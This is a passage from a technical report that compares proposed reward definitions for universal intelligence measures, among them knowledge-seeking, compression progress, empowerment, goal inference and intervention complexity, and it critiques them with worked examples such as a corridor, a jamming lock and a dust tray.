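AIXI needs someone to supply its rewards, so Orseau concluded in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* that it is not fully autonomous. The paper proposed a knowledge-seeking agent, whose only aim is to explore its world completely. Like AIXI, this agent bases its beliefs on the universal mixture ξ, but it maximises how much it learns instead of a reward.

There is more than one way to measure what an agent finds out. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, compare an agent that seeks surprise with one that seeks information. An observation with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p bits, so an observation with a probability of 1/8 is worth 3 bits. If e stands for everything the agent perceives from now until some final step m, the two agents maximise these quantities:

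- Entropy-seeking agent (surprise): the expected value of −log₂ ξ(e)
- Information-seeking agent (information): the expected value of log₂ (ν(e) / ξ(e))

Here ν is the environment that produces e, and the expectation covers every environment the agent considers possible, weighted by its current beliefs. When ν predicts e much better than the blend does, the ratio is large and seeing e shifts the agent's beliefs strongly towards ν.

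Suppose the agent considers two environments equally likely. A closed box contains a red ball in one of them and a blue ball in the other. Both environments also contain a fair eight-sided die.

| Action | Expected surprise | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| Open the box | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Roll the die | 3 bits | 0 bits |

The entropy-seeking agent never opens the box. With ten steps left, rolling ten times is worth 30 bits, while opening the box and rolling nine times is worth 28. The information-seeking agent opens the box, because rolling the die gives it no information about which environment it is in.

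Expected surprise equals expected information plus the noise that would remain even if the agent knew its environment. Deterministic environments have no such noise, so the two definitions coincide there, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) showed that the information-seeking agent does not count noise as information and avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps, where there is little left to learn.

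Leike and Hutter found that surprise can mislead an agent even without this kind of noise, if the environment may stop responding. In their example, action α produces an observation with probability 0.1, and the observation is 0 in one environment and 1 in the other. Action β produces the observation 0 with probability 0.5 in both. Only α can help the agent learn which environment it is in. But if the agent calculates expected surprise from these probabilities and ignores the chance of getting no observation, it gets about 0.43 bits for α and 0.5 bits for β, so it prefers β. If it first rescales the observation probabilities for each action to add up to 1, it gets 1 bit for α and 0 for β.

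Knowledge-seeking agents learn their environments more thoroughly than AIXI does. A Bayesian agent like AIXI eventually learns the value of its own policy, but it generally doesn't learn what would have happened if it had acted differently. The information-seeking agent learns both. Tor Lattimore used this strength in BayesExp, which explores whenever the information it could gain exceeds a threshold. Otherwise it pursues ordinary reward, so knowledge-seeking supplements the reward rather than replacing it.

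To use information as the reward in Υ, one could score each policy by how much an ideal observer with beliefs ξ would learn from watching it. This needs no teacher, but the score depends on what the observer believed beforehand. Opening a box to see whether its contents are red or blue gives 1 bit to an observer who considers the two equally likely, but only about 0.08 bits on average to one who is 99% sure of red. Since the weights in ξ come from the reference machine, changing the machine would change the reward. The reward also doesn't measure achievement. A chess player who worked out everything about an opponent's play and then lost every game on purpose would get no less reward for losing.

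### Compression progress

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for learning. The agent stores its growing history of observations and tries to compress it. In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), he rewards the agent for actions that improve its ability to compress this history. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he calls the rate of improvement "interestingness" and describes it as the steepness of the learning curve.

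Suppose the history contains 10,000 bits. If they are static from an untuned television, the compressor needs about 10,000 bits to describe them however long the agent studies them, so the agent gets no reward. If they are all zeros, a short program describes them from the start, and the agent again gets no reward. If they are a repeating melody that the agent hasn't recognised yet, recognising it may reduce the description from 10,000 bits to 1,000. The agent then gets a reward of 9,000, and nothing more once it knows the melody. The die from the previous example gives this agent no lasting reward either, since nobody gets better at predicting a fair die.

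Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, gives a version that is easier to calculate. The reward is how much an update to the agent's predictive model reduces prediction error over the next H steps, compared with the model just before the update. Csaky then subtracts penalties for observing, acting, computing and storing memories, each with its own weight that somebody has to set.

Compression progress avoids the noise problem, but the reward depends on the learner. Two agents with the same policy may receive different rewards because one has a better compressor, but Υ has to give them the same score. An expert who recognises the melody immediately also has less room for improvement than a beginner, which is a strange result for a measure of intelligence. Giving every agent the same compressor would solve this, but someone would have to choose it. The ideal compressor, which always finds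 the shortest program, isn't computable and can't improve, so there would be no progress to reward. Schmidhuber's definition is for observers with limited computing power, and it makes more sense as a motive for such a learner than as a way to compare learners.

### Rewarding influence

An agent can know a great deal about its environment without being able to change it. Empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later observes. The empowerment of a state s over k steps, in the standard definition that Csaky gives, is

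max I(A ; O | s)

where A is the agent's next k actions, O is the observation that follows them, and I is mutual information, the average number of bits that O reveals about A. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions at random. Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity, and use it to measure how much information a noisy telephone line can carry. In the case of empowerment, the environment is the line, and the agent uses its actions to send messages to its later self.

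In a deterministic environment, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can bring about and tell apart. For example, a hall might have four doors, each leading to a room that looks different. If the agent picks a door at random, the room it sees reveals which of four equally likely doors it took, so the hall has an empowerment of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a dead end, every action leads to the same observation, so the empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

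Noise lowers empowerment. If each of the four doors leads to a random room, the agent still sees four different outcomes, but the room doesn't depend on which door it chose, so the empowerment is 0. Less noise lowers empowerment less. If each of two buttons always lights its own lamp, the empowerment is 1 bit, and if each lights the other button's lamp 11% of the time, it is about half a bit.

Empowerment comes closer than information to a reward derived from the environment alone, because anyone who knows the dynamics can calculate it without prior beliefs about which environment it is. But it depends on the number of steps, k. Suppose a landing has only two doors, each leading to another hall with four rooms of its own, and an agent stays in any room it enters. Over one step, the original hall has 2 bits of empowerment and the landing has 1. Over two steps, the original hall still has 2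 bits, but the landing has log₂ 8 = 3. So an agent prefers the original hall if it looks one step ahead and the landing if it looks two steps ahead.

The value also depends on the agent's sensors, because two rooms that look the same count as one outcome. Empowerment's main failure is that it rewards having options rather than using them. If the agent can set a panel of ten lamps to any of 1,024 patterns in a single action, standing at the panel gives it 10 bits of empowerment. The agent would therefore rather stand there than in the hall, even if the patterns affect nothing else. Once there, it has no reason to prefer one pattern to another.

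In a working draft, Csaky hypothesises that learning progress and useful control tend to increase together in embedded agents with limited resources. If so, rewards based on information and on influence would often lead to similar behaviour. Csaky limits the hypothesis to a range of tasks and acknowledges exceptions. For instance, the motion of the planets is easy to predict but impossible to control. An agent can also have complete control of the lamp panel while learning almost nothing from it.

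### Interactivity

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, measure how far an agent's future depends on its past. They treat the agent as part of its environment. Their example environment is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a fixed local rule. This grid can simulate any computer, so a finite patch of it can be an agent.

The agent's behaviour is the record of its inputs and outputs. Its interactivity is the complexity of its behaviour over the next T steps, minus the complexity of the same behaviour for someone who already has the record of the past:

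interactivity = K(future) − K(future given past)

Suppose each step produces one bit and T is 1,000. The difference is close to 0 if the agent's future record is all zeros, because both terms are small, and also if the record is random, because both terms are about 1,000. The difference is large only when the future is complex in itself but predictable from the past.

Lewandowski and colleagues calculate K using the environment itself as the reference machine, which they call the canonical choice. This settles the machine for a single environment, because the environment's own rules determine which programs are short, but it would not do so for Υ, which needs one machine for all environments.

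Their claim that interactivity measures an agent's capability for continual adaptation is, in their own words, speculative. An agent that memorises 1,000 random bits and replays them over and over isn't adapting to anything, yet its interactivity is close to 1,000, because the bits are complex and the past contains all of them. The agent needs enough memory to store the bits, which agrees with a theorem in the same paper that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity.

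Since K is not computable, the practical version replaces complexity with prediction error. It compares a predictor that has stopped learning with one that continues to learn, and rewards the agent for experience on which the learning one does better. In the experiment, the agent observed only its own actions. Deep networks with a standard nonlinear component failed to sustain interactivity and produced actions with no predictable structure. Deep linear networks sustained it by producing slowly changing waves, and adding layers helped them much more than widening the layers. The experiment tests continual learning without an external environment, as intended. But an agent that can collect reward without an external environment may achieve little in one, so this reward would not suit Υ.

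### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain an agent's behaviour. A reward of 1 for doing whatever the agent does is always a trivial answer, so every policy is optimal for some reward. *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* describes a related "degeneracy problem", in which very simple agents that don't model the world are optimal for some goals. It considers whether we can judge an agent's intelligence without fixing the goal in advance.

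One remedy is to prefer simple goals. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) describes a 2018 method by Orseau and others that gives simple utility functions more prior weight. The method assumes that an agent with a goal usually takes the best action for that goal and occasionally acts at random. An observer can then calculate the probability that a system is an agent with a goal rather than a device.

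Vanessa Kosoy proposed a definition that compares the complexity of a goal with the complexity of the behaviour needed to achieve it. In this definition, a policy π has a goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and a set of prior beliefs ζ such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

C(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + C(U) + g

C measures complexity, and D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) measures how far the beliefs depart from ζ₀, a simplicity-weighted mixture like ξ. Policies thus score highly if they do well at a hard task that is simple to state.

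The trivial reward gains nothing under this definition. If π is a list of instructions that takes 500 bits, a reward for following the list also takes about 500 bits, so g is about 0. Chess is different, because the rules are short and good play is hard. But if C counts only program length, good play is also short to describe, as "search all continuations and pick the best move". Kosoy therefore first defined C to include the time and memory the program uses, with a price for each resource. Suppose the rules and beliefs cost 300, and the cheapest policy that plays as well as π costs 450 because it has to run for so long. Then g is 150. (These numbers are invented.)

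Kosoy later noticed that program length is enough if the beliefs can be uncomputable, as ζ₀ is, since then there may be no computable policy that does as well. In this version, changing the reference machine changes g by at most a constant, whereas under Υ the same change can reverse the ranking of agents. But the definition doesn't guarantee a unique goal. Kosoy conjectured that policies with a high g have a well-defined goal, meaning that acting on any goal that fits the policy would also serve the other goals that fit it. Kosoy came to think that the formal statement of this conjecture was false, but that another version might work.

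### The reward and its negative

Kosoy's definition considers only goals that the agent is good at achieving. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption because people often act against their own interests. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which is a rule that turns any reward into a policy and contains all of the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

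Suppose Carol always chooses tea over coffee. Each of these pairs explains it:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Carol prefers tea | She chooses what she prefers |
| Carol prefers coffee | She chooses the opposite of what she prefers |
| Carol has no preferences | She chooses tea regardless |
| Carol gets a reward of 1 for whatever she in fact does | She takes the action with the highest immediate reward |

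Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows Carol's whole policy, so observing more of her choices cannot separate these explanations. Every reward is compatible with every policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy.

Simplicity doesn't separate the pair (p, R) from its opposite (−p, −R) either, where −p does with a reward what p would do with its negative. Adding an instruction that reverses both parts turns a program for either pair into a program for the other. So in any language where this instruction is short, the complexities of the two pairs differ by at most a few bits.

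A similar argument applies to the last two rows of the table. Running the planner on the reward in any pair that fits gives the policy, and a few more instructions turn the policy into "no preferences, acts this way regardless", so no pair that fits can be much simpler than this one. The explanation we would consider correct is probably much more complex, since it has to specify the person's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but present it as a conjecture.

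The result requires a "reasonable" language, in which the basic operations are short. One could choose a language in which the correct pair has a one-bit program, just as Hibbard's machine gave a one-bit program to a favoured environment, but that would require already knowing the correct pair. Mistakes about the reward can also be serious. Without any assumption about the planner, whatever policy a helper adopts on Carol's behalf, there is some reward compatible with her behaviour under which that policy falls short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

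Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring a reward requires normative assumptions, such as what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want. Kosoy's definition also relies on one, that the agent is competent. It excludes the reversed reward because Carol does so badly at getting coffee that very simple policies do at least as well. Assuming competence is reasonable for many agents, but it makes the approach circular as a way to fix the reward in Υ, because Υ needs the reward to measure competence.

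### Acting without a reward

*Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) drops the assumption that purposeful behaviour needs a reward. A child who learns to take turns picks up a pattern from other people and continues it, often without an explicit reward. Ortega's agent also continues patterns, using a mixture of all computable programs that generate complete histories, including the actions. At each step it samples an action from what the currently plausible programs would do next.

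The agent must not treat its own actions as evidence. Suppose it considers two programs equally likely, one in which the correct move is "left" and one in which it is "right", and it happens to choose "left". If it updated on this choice as it would on an observation, it would become certain that "left" was correct merely because it had chosen it. Ortega's rule keeps both probabilities at 1/2 until the agent observes the environment's response.

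Ortega considers a setting where the world sometimes demonstrates the continuation and sometimes leaves it to the agent. Ortega then compares the agent's actions with those the world would have produced in its place. If the target behaviour is computable and deterministic, the expected number of mismatches is finite. Reward maximisation is one of many patterns the agent can learn this way. The approach needs no reward, but an evaluator would still have to choose the behaviour for the agent to imitate.

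### Choices that remain

None of these proposals is canonical:

| Proposal | Choices it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Knowledge-seeking | The prior, the class of environments it covers, and the final step m |
| Compression progress | The compressor, how it learns, and the stretch of history that counts |
| Empowerment | The number of steps k, and what counts as an action or a distinguishable observation |
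| Interactivity | The horizon T and, in practice, the predictor |
| Goal-directed intelligence | The prices of the resources or, without them, the reference machine up to a constant |
| Planner–reward inference | The normative assumptions and the language |
| Universal imitation | The prior over programs, the behaviour to imitate, and the rule for whose turn it is |

The horizon is a particular problem for Υ, because m, k and T are free parameters of the kind Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid. An environment's dynamics also don't determine whether learning about it matters more than influencing it, so we would still have to choose between the proposals. Empowerment is the closest of them to McCane's intervention complexity, but it counts the outcomes an agent can select without considering how difficult each one is to bring about.

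## Intervention complexity and its five properties

Where empowerment counts the outcomes an agent can bring about, McCane proposes to reward each outcome according to what it costs to bring about. The cost depends on a resource function ρ, a rule for how much an intervention uses up. In the abstract, McCane lists five properties of this reward without defining them or giving a formula, so the definitions that follow are reconstructions. The name suggests that the intervention complexity (IC) of an outcome o in an environment μ is

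IC(o | μ) = min { ρ(p) : running the program p in μ brings about o }

An intervention is a program that chooses actions, and an outcome is something that can be true of the environment afterwards, such as "the door is open". The proposal appears in a single preprint, which McCane posted in May 2026 and has since revised. No one seems to have published a reply.

Two small environments will help to test it, with ρ counting actions:

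- The corridor has 1,001 positions. The agent starts at the left end, and each action moves it one step left or right. The goal lies 1,000 steps to the right, at the other end, so it costs 1,000 actions.
- The jamming lock has three keys, marked "0", "1" and "open". It opens after 100 correct binary keys and a final "open", so opening it costs 101 actions. The builder chose the 100 keys by flipping coins, and one wrong key jams the lock for good.

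IC takes the minimum over all programs, including one that happens to contain the right combination, so it doesn't count the work of finding that combination. Someone who had to guess the binary keys would open about one such lock in 10³⁰. But if difficulty is measured in actions, reaching the end of the corridor is about ten times as hard as opening the lock.

IC assigns a number of actions to every state, not just the goal. It is 600 for position 600, 50 for the lock after 50 correct keys, and 1 for the jammed lock. One way to turn IC into a reward is to base the agent's total reward on the highest IC it reaches, giving it part of that total each time it sets a new record. The end of the corridor and the open lock then earn the most, but only because no other state in their environments has a higher IC. If the corridor were one step longer, position 1,001 would earn more than the goal.

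Someone also has to choose what counts as an outcome. If an outcome is a position or a state of the lock, the intervention complexities are those given above. If it is the complete history, then in a deterministic environment every history of 1,000 actions takes exactly 1,000 actions to produce, and the reward measures only how long the agent has been acting. Empowerment had a similar problem with rooms that look the same.

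Under this reading of IC, the five properties could say the following:

- Environment-derivedness: the reward for an outcome depends only on the environment's dynamics and on ρ.
- Universality: a single rule gives a reward for every outcome in every computable environment.
- Minimality: the reward depends only on the outcome's least cost. Two outcomes with the same least cost earn the same, whatever environments they are in and however the agent gets there.
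- Sensitivity: outcomes with different least costs earn different rewards.
- Achievement preference: an outcome with a higher least cost never earns less than one with a lower least cost.

### Environment-derivedness and universality

Environment-derivedness rules out rewards that a designer adds to the dynamics, such as a bonus of 50 for visiting position 600, and rewards that depend on the learner, such as compression progress. IC has this property in both environments because the layout of the corridor and the mechanism of the lock determine IC's values once we have defined what an outcome is.

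IC is therefore very different from an ordinary goal, because it depends on how hard an outcome is to get, and making the outcome easier to get lowers its value. Bowling and colleagues use "goals" to mean preferences over histories. These preferences make no reference to the environment, which only limits the histories that can occur. Suppose somebody installs a door straight from the left end of the corridor to the goal. A person who wants to be at the goal would still want to be there and would welcome the door, but under IC the value of being there drops from 1,000 to 1.

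Universality rules out rewards that make sense only in some environments, such as points for captured chess pieces. IC covers every deterministic environment if we set it to infinity for impossible outcomes. This is harmless because no agent ever receives that value as a reward.

Chance makes universality harder. Suppose each correct key has a 1% chance of jamming the lock. The best program now opens it with probability 0.99¹⁰¹, or about 36%. If a program "brings about" an outcome when it succeeds at least a third of the time, opening the lock still takes 101 actions. If it has to succeed at least half the time, no program qualifies, and the number of actions required is defined as infinite. A universal rule therefore needs a threshold or another way to penalize unreliable success, and the dynamics don't provide one.

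The same complication arises in earlier work on task difficulty. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) measures difficulty by the number of computational steps in a Levin search, which tries programs and gives shorter ones more time. The search must be modified before it can handle random behaviour.

### Minimality and sensitivity

Minimality rules out rewards for effort. An agent that paces up and down for 1,000 steps before walking to the goal takes 2,000 actions, but the goal is still worth 1,000. Without this property, an agent could increase its reward without limit by wasting resources.

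*From Grind to Grasp* uses a similar minimum, called computational depth, which is the least work needed to produce an output from a description close to the shortest possible. The limit on the description matters because a longer one can save work, for instance by containing results that a shorter program would have to calculate. IC measured in actions has no such limit, so a program can contain the lock's whole combination without increasing the IC.

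A minimum also ignores how many interventions would work. A lock that accepted half of all combinations would still take 101 actions, even though half of all random guesses would open it on average. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* likewise bases difficulty on the best policy alone, but suggests that including more policies, weighted by a universal distribution, would be more robust. With that weighting, the lock that accepts half of all combinations would be much easier than the original.

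Sensitivity rules out pass-or-fail rewards, such as 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. Under IC, position 999 earns more than position 998, and each correct key adds to the reward. But sensitivity doesn't separate outcomes that are equally hard to reach. A correct first key and a wrong first key both lead to states that take one action to reach, so they earn the same reward, even though the wrong key ruins the lock permanently and the correct one is progress. The wrong key lowers the agent's total reward only because the agent can't collect the later rewards.

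### Achievement preference

Environment-derivedness, universality, minimality and sensitivity do not determine the sign of the reward. If IC satisfies them, so does −IC, which makes harder outcomes bad. An agent that maximises −IC stays at the left end of the corridor and never touches the lock. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same ambiguity when inferring goals from behaviour, where simplicity could not distinguish a reward from its negative. Achievement preference fixes the sign by stipulating that harder outcomes are better.

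McCane says the result "does not require external normative input". But achievement preference looks like such an input, because nothing in the dynamics of a corridor makes the far end better than the near end. Somebody who valued caution above all might prefer −IC, since it favours leaving things as they are.

There is a good reply if the aim is only to measure intelligence. An agent can usually get the best possible score under −IC by doing nothing, which takes no skill, so −IC would be a useless test. Achievement preference is then a judgement about what a test should detect, like Legg and Hutter's decision to reward the correct use of Occam's razor. This reply doesn't justify using IC as an agent's goal. McCane also discusses implications for pre-training universal agents, and someone who trains an agent to bring about high-IC outcomes needs a reason to want those outcomes.

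### Do the properties single out one reward?

In the abstract, McCane claims that IC has the five properties, not that it is the only reward with them. Under the statements above, it isn't. Minimality makes the reward some function f of IC, sensitivity requires f to give different values for different costs, and achievement preference forbids it to decrease. Together they require

reward = f(IC), where f is strictly increasing

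and every such f satisfies all five properties. A few candidates show what each property does:

| Reward for an outcome | Environment-derived | Universal | Minimal | Sensitive | Prefers achievement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| IC / (1 + IC) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| −IC | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1 if IC is at least 100, otherwise 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
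| IC, plus 50 at position 600 of the corridor | No | Yes | No | No | No |

IC has to be rescaled, because Υ requires total rewards of at most 1 and the goal of the corridor has an IC of 1,000. The formula IC/(1 + IC) keeps every reward below 1 and preserves the order of outcomes, but it changes which risks are worth taking. Suppose an agent can either open the lock for certain or take an 11% chance of reaching the end of the corridor and otherwise get nothing. Without rescaling, the gamble is worth 110 and the lock 101, so the agent should gamble. After rescaling, the gamble is worth about 0.11 and the lock 0.99, so the agent should open the lock.

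Rescaling can also reverse the ranking of agents. Say that Alice walks to the end of the corridor but presses a wrong first key, while Bob walks only halfway but opens the lock. For simplicity, give both environments the same weight:

| Agent | Total IC | Total IC / (1 + IC) |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1,000 + 1 = 1,001 | 0.999 + 0.500 = 1.499 |
| Bob | 500 + 101 = 601 | 0.998 + 0.990 = 1.988 |

Alice ranks above Bob under plain intervention complexity, but below him after rescaling. The five properties don't favour either ranking, so the reward isn't canonical even for a fixed ρ.

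Requiring rewards to add across independent tasks would reduce this freedom to the choice of a unit, but it is incompatible with the bound of 1 on reward in Υ. Under this requirement, the reward for doing two independent tasks one after the other is the sum of their separate rewards. Walking the corridor and then opening the lock would take 1,101 actions, so f(1,101) would have to equal f(1,000) + f(101). Since this must hold for all numbers of actions, the reward for n actions must be n times the reward for one, which exceeds 1 for large enough n, whatever the unit.

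Dividing each IC by the highest IC in the same environment would respect the bound. The end of the corridor and the open lock would then both be worth 1. However, position 101 in the corridor takes as many actions to reach as the open lock but would be worth only 0.101, which violates minimality. Universality would also fail, because an endless corridor has no highest IC.

A stricter version of minimality would require the reward to equal the least cost. This would single out IC, but only because it repeats IC's definition. "Minimality" might also mean that IC is the smallest reward with the other properties. No reward would satisfy this, because halving any positive reward gives a smaller one with the same properties.

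A uniqueness theorem for IC would be more persuasive if its conditions didn't already contain the idea of a least cost, as the reconstructed minimality condition does. Claude Shannon's theory of information, for example, starts from two conditions that don't mention logarithms: less probable events carry more information, and two independent events together carry the sum of their separate amounts. These conditions imply that the information in an event with probability p is −log p, up to the choice of unit.

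### Hard but worthless outcomes

Achievement preference is hardest to accept for outcomes that take a lot of work and that nobody wants. Suppose a tray holds 10,000 specks of dust, and each action pushes one speck out of place or back. An exact arrangement with 5,000 specks out of place takes 5,000 actions, five times as many as reaching the end of the corridor and about fifty times as many as opening the lock. Even if the lock is on a medicine cabinet, IC assigns the dust arrangement about fifty times the value of getting the medicine. It also assigns very little value to some easy but valuable outcomes, such as setting off a fire alarm with one push.

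A defender of IC can say that a test doesn't need to be useful. Lifting a barbell and putting it down again achieves nothing, but it shows how strong somebody is. On this view, arranging the dust shows what the agent can do, even though nobody wants the arrangement.

But the dust is a poor test even of ability. Pushing 5,000 specks takes more patience than pushing five but no more skill, and an agent that pushes specks at random also does very well. After 20,000 random pushes, about 4,900 specks are out of place, so the tray is in a state that takes about 4,900 actions to reach. IC rewards the agent for whatever arrangement it ends up with, even if it didn't aim for it. In the corridor, by contrast, an agent that moves at random for 1,000 steps typically gets only a few dozen steps from the start, and in the lock a random agent soon presses a wrong key. IC measured in actions therefore favours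 random behaviour in environments with many independent parts to disturb.

Requiring the agent to announce an arrangement in advance would solve this, since random pushes would almost never produce it. But then either the agent or the evaluator would have to choose a target, and the reward would no longer come from the environment alone.

In real work, a solution that is hard to find can also have little value. *How to measure optimisation power* argues that we need not fear an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than a human's but only slightly better. *From Grind to Grasp* describes how, in September 2026, OpenAI reported that roughly 10,000 AI agents had produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The agents worked for 88 hours and generated about 130 billion tokens, or pieces of text. Days earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao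 had argued that solving such problems is mainly a proxy for developing understanding. In his view, a solution would add almost no value to mathematics if an autonomous system found it with enormous computing power and did not make its process public.

*From Grind to Grasp* argues that the scale of the computation doesn't settle the question. A proof improves people's understanding if it gives them ideas or methods that reduce their work on related problems, and one follow-up paper built on OpenAI's theorem the next day. The 130 billion tokens also wouldn't determine the proof's IC, because they are what the agents used, not the least that would have been enough.

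### Measures that start from a preference

Eliezer Yudkowsky's measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* avoids the problem of the dust by taking a preference ordering as an input. It also needs a way to measure the space of outcomes, such as counting them. Optimization power increases by one bit each time the fraction of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved is halved.

The tray has 2^10,000 arrangements. If the agent wanted one exact arrangement and produced it, the agent gets 10,000 bits. If the agent doesn't care about dust, it gets 0 bits, because every arrangement is at least as good as the one it produced. In both cases, IC assigns 5,000 to an arrangement with 5,000 displaced specks.

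The measure also reverses the order of the other two examples. The end of the corridor is one position out of 1,001, so reaching it scores about 10 bits. Only one binary sequence out of 2^100 opens the lock, so opening it scores 100 bits. This fits the intuition that the lock is harder, but the evaluator has to supply the preference and decide what to count.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* asks whether optimisation could have a theory like Shannon's, with a consistent scale across different contexts. Suppose we compare what an agent achieves with what would have happened by default, given a utility function that says how good each outcome is. The following conditions on a measure of optimisation all seem natural:

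- The measure changes continuously when the probabilities or utilities do.
- Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number makes no difference.
- Adding the same number to all utilities makes no difference.
- The measure is zero if the agent leaves expected utility unchanged.
- Higher expected utility always means more optimisation.
- A random mixture of two results counts as the corresponding average of their scores.

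The only measures that satisfy all six conditions are expected utility on an adjusted scale. By the last condition, the measure is the expected value of some number attached to each outcome. Because higher expected utility always means more optimisation, these numbers rank every gamble exactly as the utilities do. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, they are therefore the utilities up to scale and zero point, and the zero point has to be the default.

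The researcher Scott Garrabrant suggested a measure that drops the condition about mixtures. It credits an agent with the least disturbance that would have achieved a result at least as good, where disturbance is how far the probabilities move from the default. An agent that disturbs a great deal for a small improvement gets little credit, because a smaller disturbance would have been enough. Like IC, the measure takes a minimum over ways of getting a result, but it uses the utility function to determine which results are good enough, so an agent would get no credit for rearranging dust that doesn't affect its utility.

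Other measures can satisfy natural conditions without reducing to expected utility. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* proves several desirable properties of a measure that can work with a known utility function, a class of possible utility functions, or just a set of variables. The last option needs no stated goal, but someone has to choose the variables, much as someone has to decide what counts as an outcome for IC.

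The impossibility result covers measures that take a utility function as input, so it doesn't apply directly to IC, which takes none. But when IC serves as the reward in Υ, an agent's score is an expected value, and f(IC) acts as the utility function. Choosing f then means choosing how much risk an agent should accept for a harder outcome, and the five properties don't determine that choice.

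## How the choice of resource changes the reward

Even with an agreed way to rescale intervention complexity, the reward depends on the resource function ρ. McCane lists program length, execution time and energy as examples, and also considers a version that counts actions. The abstract doesn't define these resources, so the definitions in this report are reconstructions.

### Four resources

If we count actions, an outcome is easy when it takes few of them, however intricate they are. The count depends on the action set, meaning what the agent can do in a single step. If we add a "leap" that moves the agent ten positions to the right, reaching the end of the corridor takes 100 actions instead of 1,000, which makes it easier than the jamming lock at 101. In the Legg–Hutter setting, adding an action creates a new environment, but a real corridor doesn't come with a list of actions. An engineer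 can describe the same robot as choosing motor pulses, steps or destinations, and reaching the far end might then take a million actions, 1,000 or one, respectively.

If the resource is program length, an outcome is easy when a short program brings it about, however long the program runs. Measuring program length requires a reference machine. To reach the end of the corridor, a program needs a loop and the number 1,000, which has ten binary digits. The lock's code came from coin flips, so it almost certainly can't be specified in much less than its 100 bits. The corridor therefore takes about 10 bits and the lock about 100, each plus a constant for the rest of the program, so the lock is now harder than the corridor, the reverse of the ranking by actions.

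The order can also change within the corridor. Position 617 takes fewer actions to reach than the far end, but it may need more bits. If a wall stops the agent at the end, any number of steps from 1,000 upwards will get it there, including the one the machine can express most briefly, whereas only 617 steps will take it to position 617. When the resource is bits, the goal may therefore earn less than an ordinary position partway along.

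Using program length as the resource also rewards disorder. In the tray of 10,000 dust specks, a short program can displace the first 5,000. The arrangement that results from 20,000 random pushes typically needs a program of nearly 10,000 bits, close to the maximum for any arrangement. An agent therefore gets almost the whole reward for pushing specks at random and very little for making a neat pattern. *From Grind to Grasp* calls such random results shallow, because a program that stores one can write it out without any search.

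Execution time counts steps of computation, so it requires a machine model. A machine that has to wind a single tape back and forth is slower than one that can jump to any place in its memory. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) assumes a universal machine that can simulate any other with only a polynomial slowdown. Such a slowdown could still square the time, turning a thousand steps into a million. Execution time also depends on what we choose to include in the machine at the start. A software library can count as part of the system or as outside help, and opening a lock takes much less time if its code is already in memory.

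Measuring execution time alone adds little to counting actions. Another lock might come with a tester, a short program that accepts the right 100-bit code and rejects every other, so one can check guesses without touching the keys. A search could take 2¹⁰⁰ tests, or about 40 trillion years at a billion tests per second. But IC counts only the fastest program, which already contains the code and types it in. In a deterministic environment, some program always stores the right actions and needs only a little computation for each, so the least time is roughly proportional to the number of actions.

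If the resource is program length, opening the lock with a tester takes very little of it, because "try every code and enter the one that passes" is a short program. So neither time nor length alone reflects how hard the search is.

The energy a task takes depends on the physical device. A robot that uses 10 joules for each step and 1 joule for each key press needs 10,000 joules for the corridor and 101 for the lock. If the corridor is in a video game, each step is also a key press and uses the same energy as any other.

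Computation itself also uses energy. The physicist Rolf Landauer proposed that erasing one bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2019), in *Thermodynamic costs of Turing Machines*, showed that two physical devices can carry out the same computation with very different amounts of heat. They analysed two idealised devices. If program x produces output y, the heat is, up to a constant:

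- First device: kT ln 2 × (length of x − K(y))
- Second device: kT ln 2 × K(x given y)

On the first device, a program releases energy for every bit by which it exceeds the shortest one. A program that stores a million zeros and prints them is almost a million bits longer than necessary, so it releases about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. On the second device, the same program releases only a constant amount, because the program is easy to reconstruct from its output.

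On both devices, the least heat for any output stays below a fixed bound. The first device achieves this with the shortest program, and the second with a program that just prints the output. If ρ counted only this heat, it need not be larger for a code of a million bits than for a code of a hundred, and the reward would carry very little information about difficulty. The second device is a theoretical limit that buildable devices can approach but not reach. A device tailored to one input can release far less heat on that input than the second device does, if the tailored device's behaviour is complex enough.

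Real robots also use energy to press keys and turn wheels, so measuring energy is likely to work like counting actions, with each action weighted by the energy it uses.

The next table leaves out energy and adds a combination of length and time. The figures that involve program length omit a constant.

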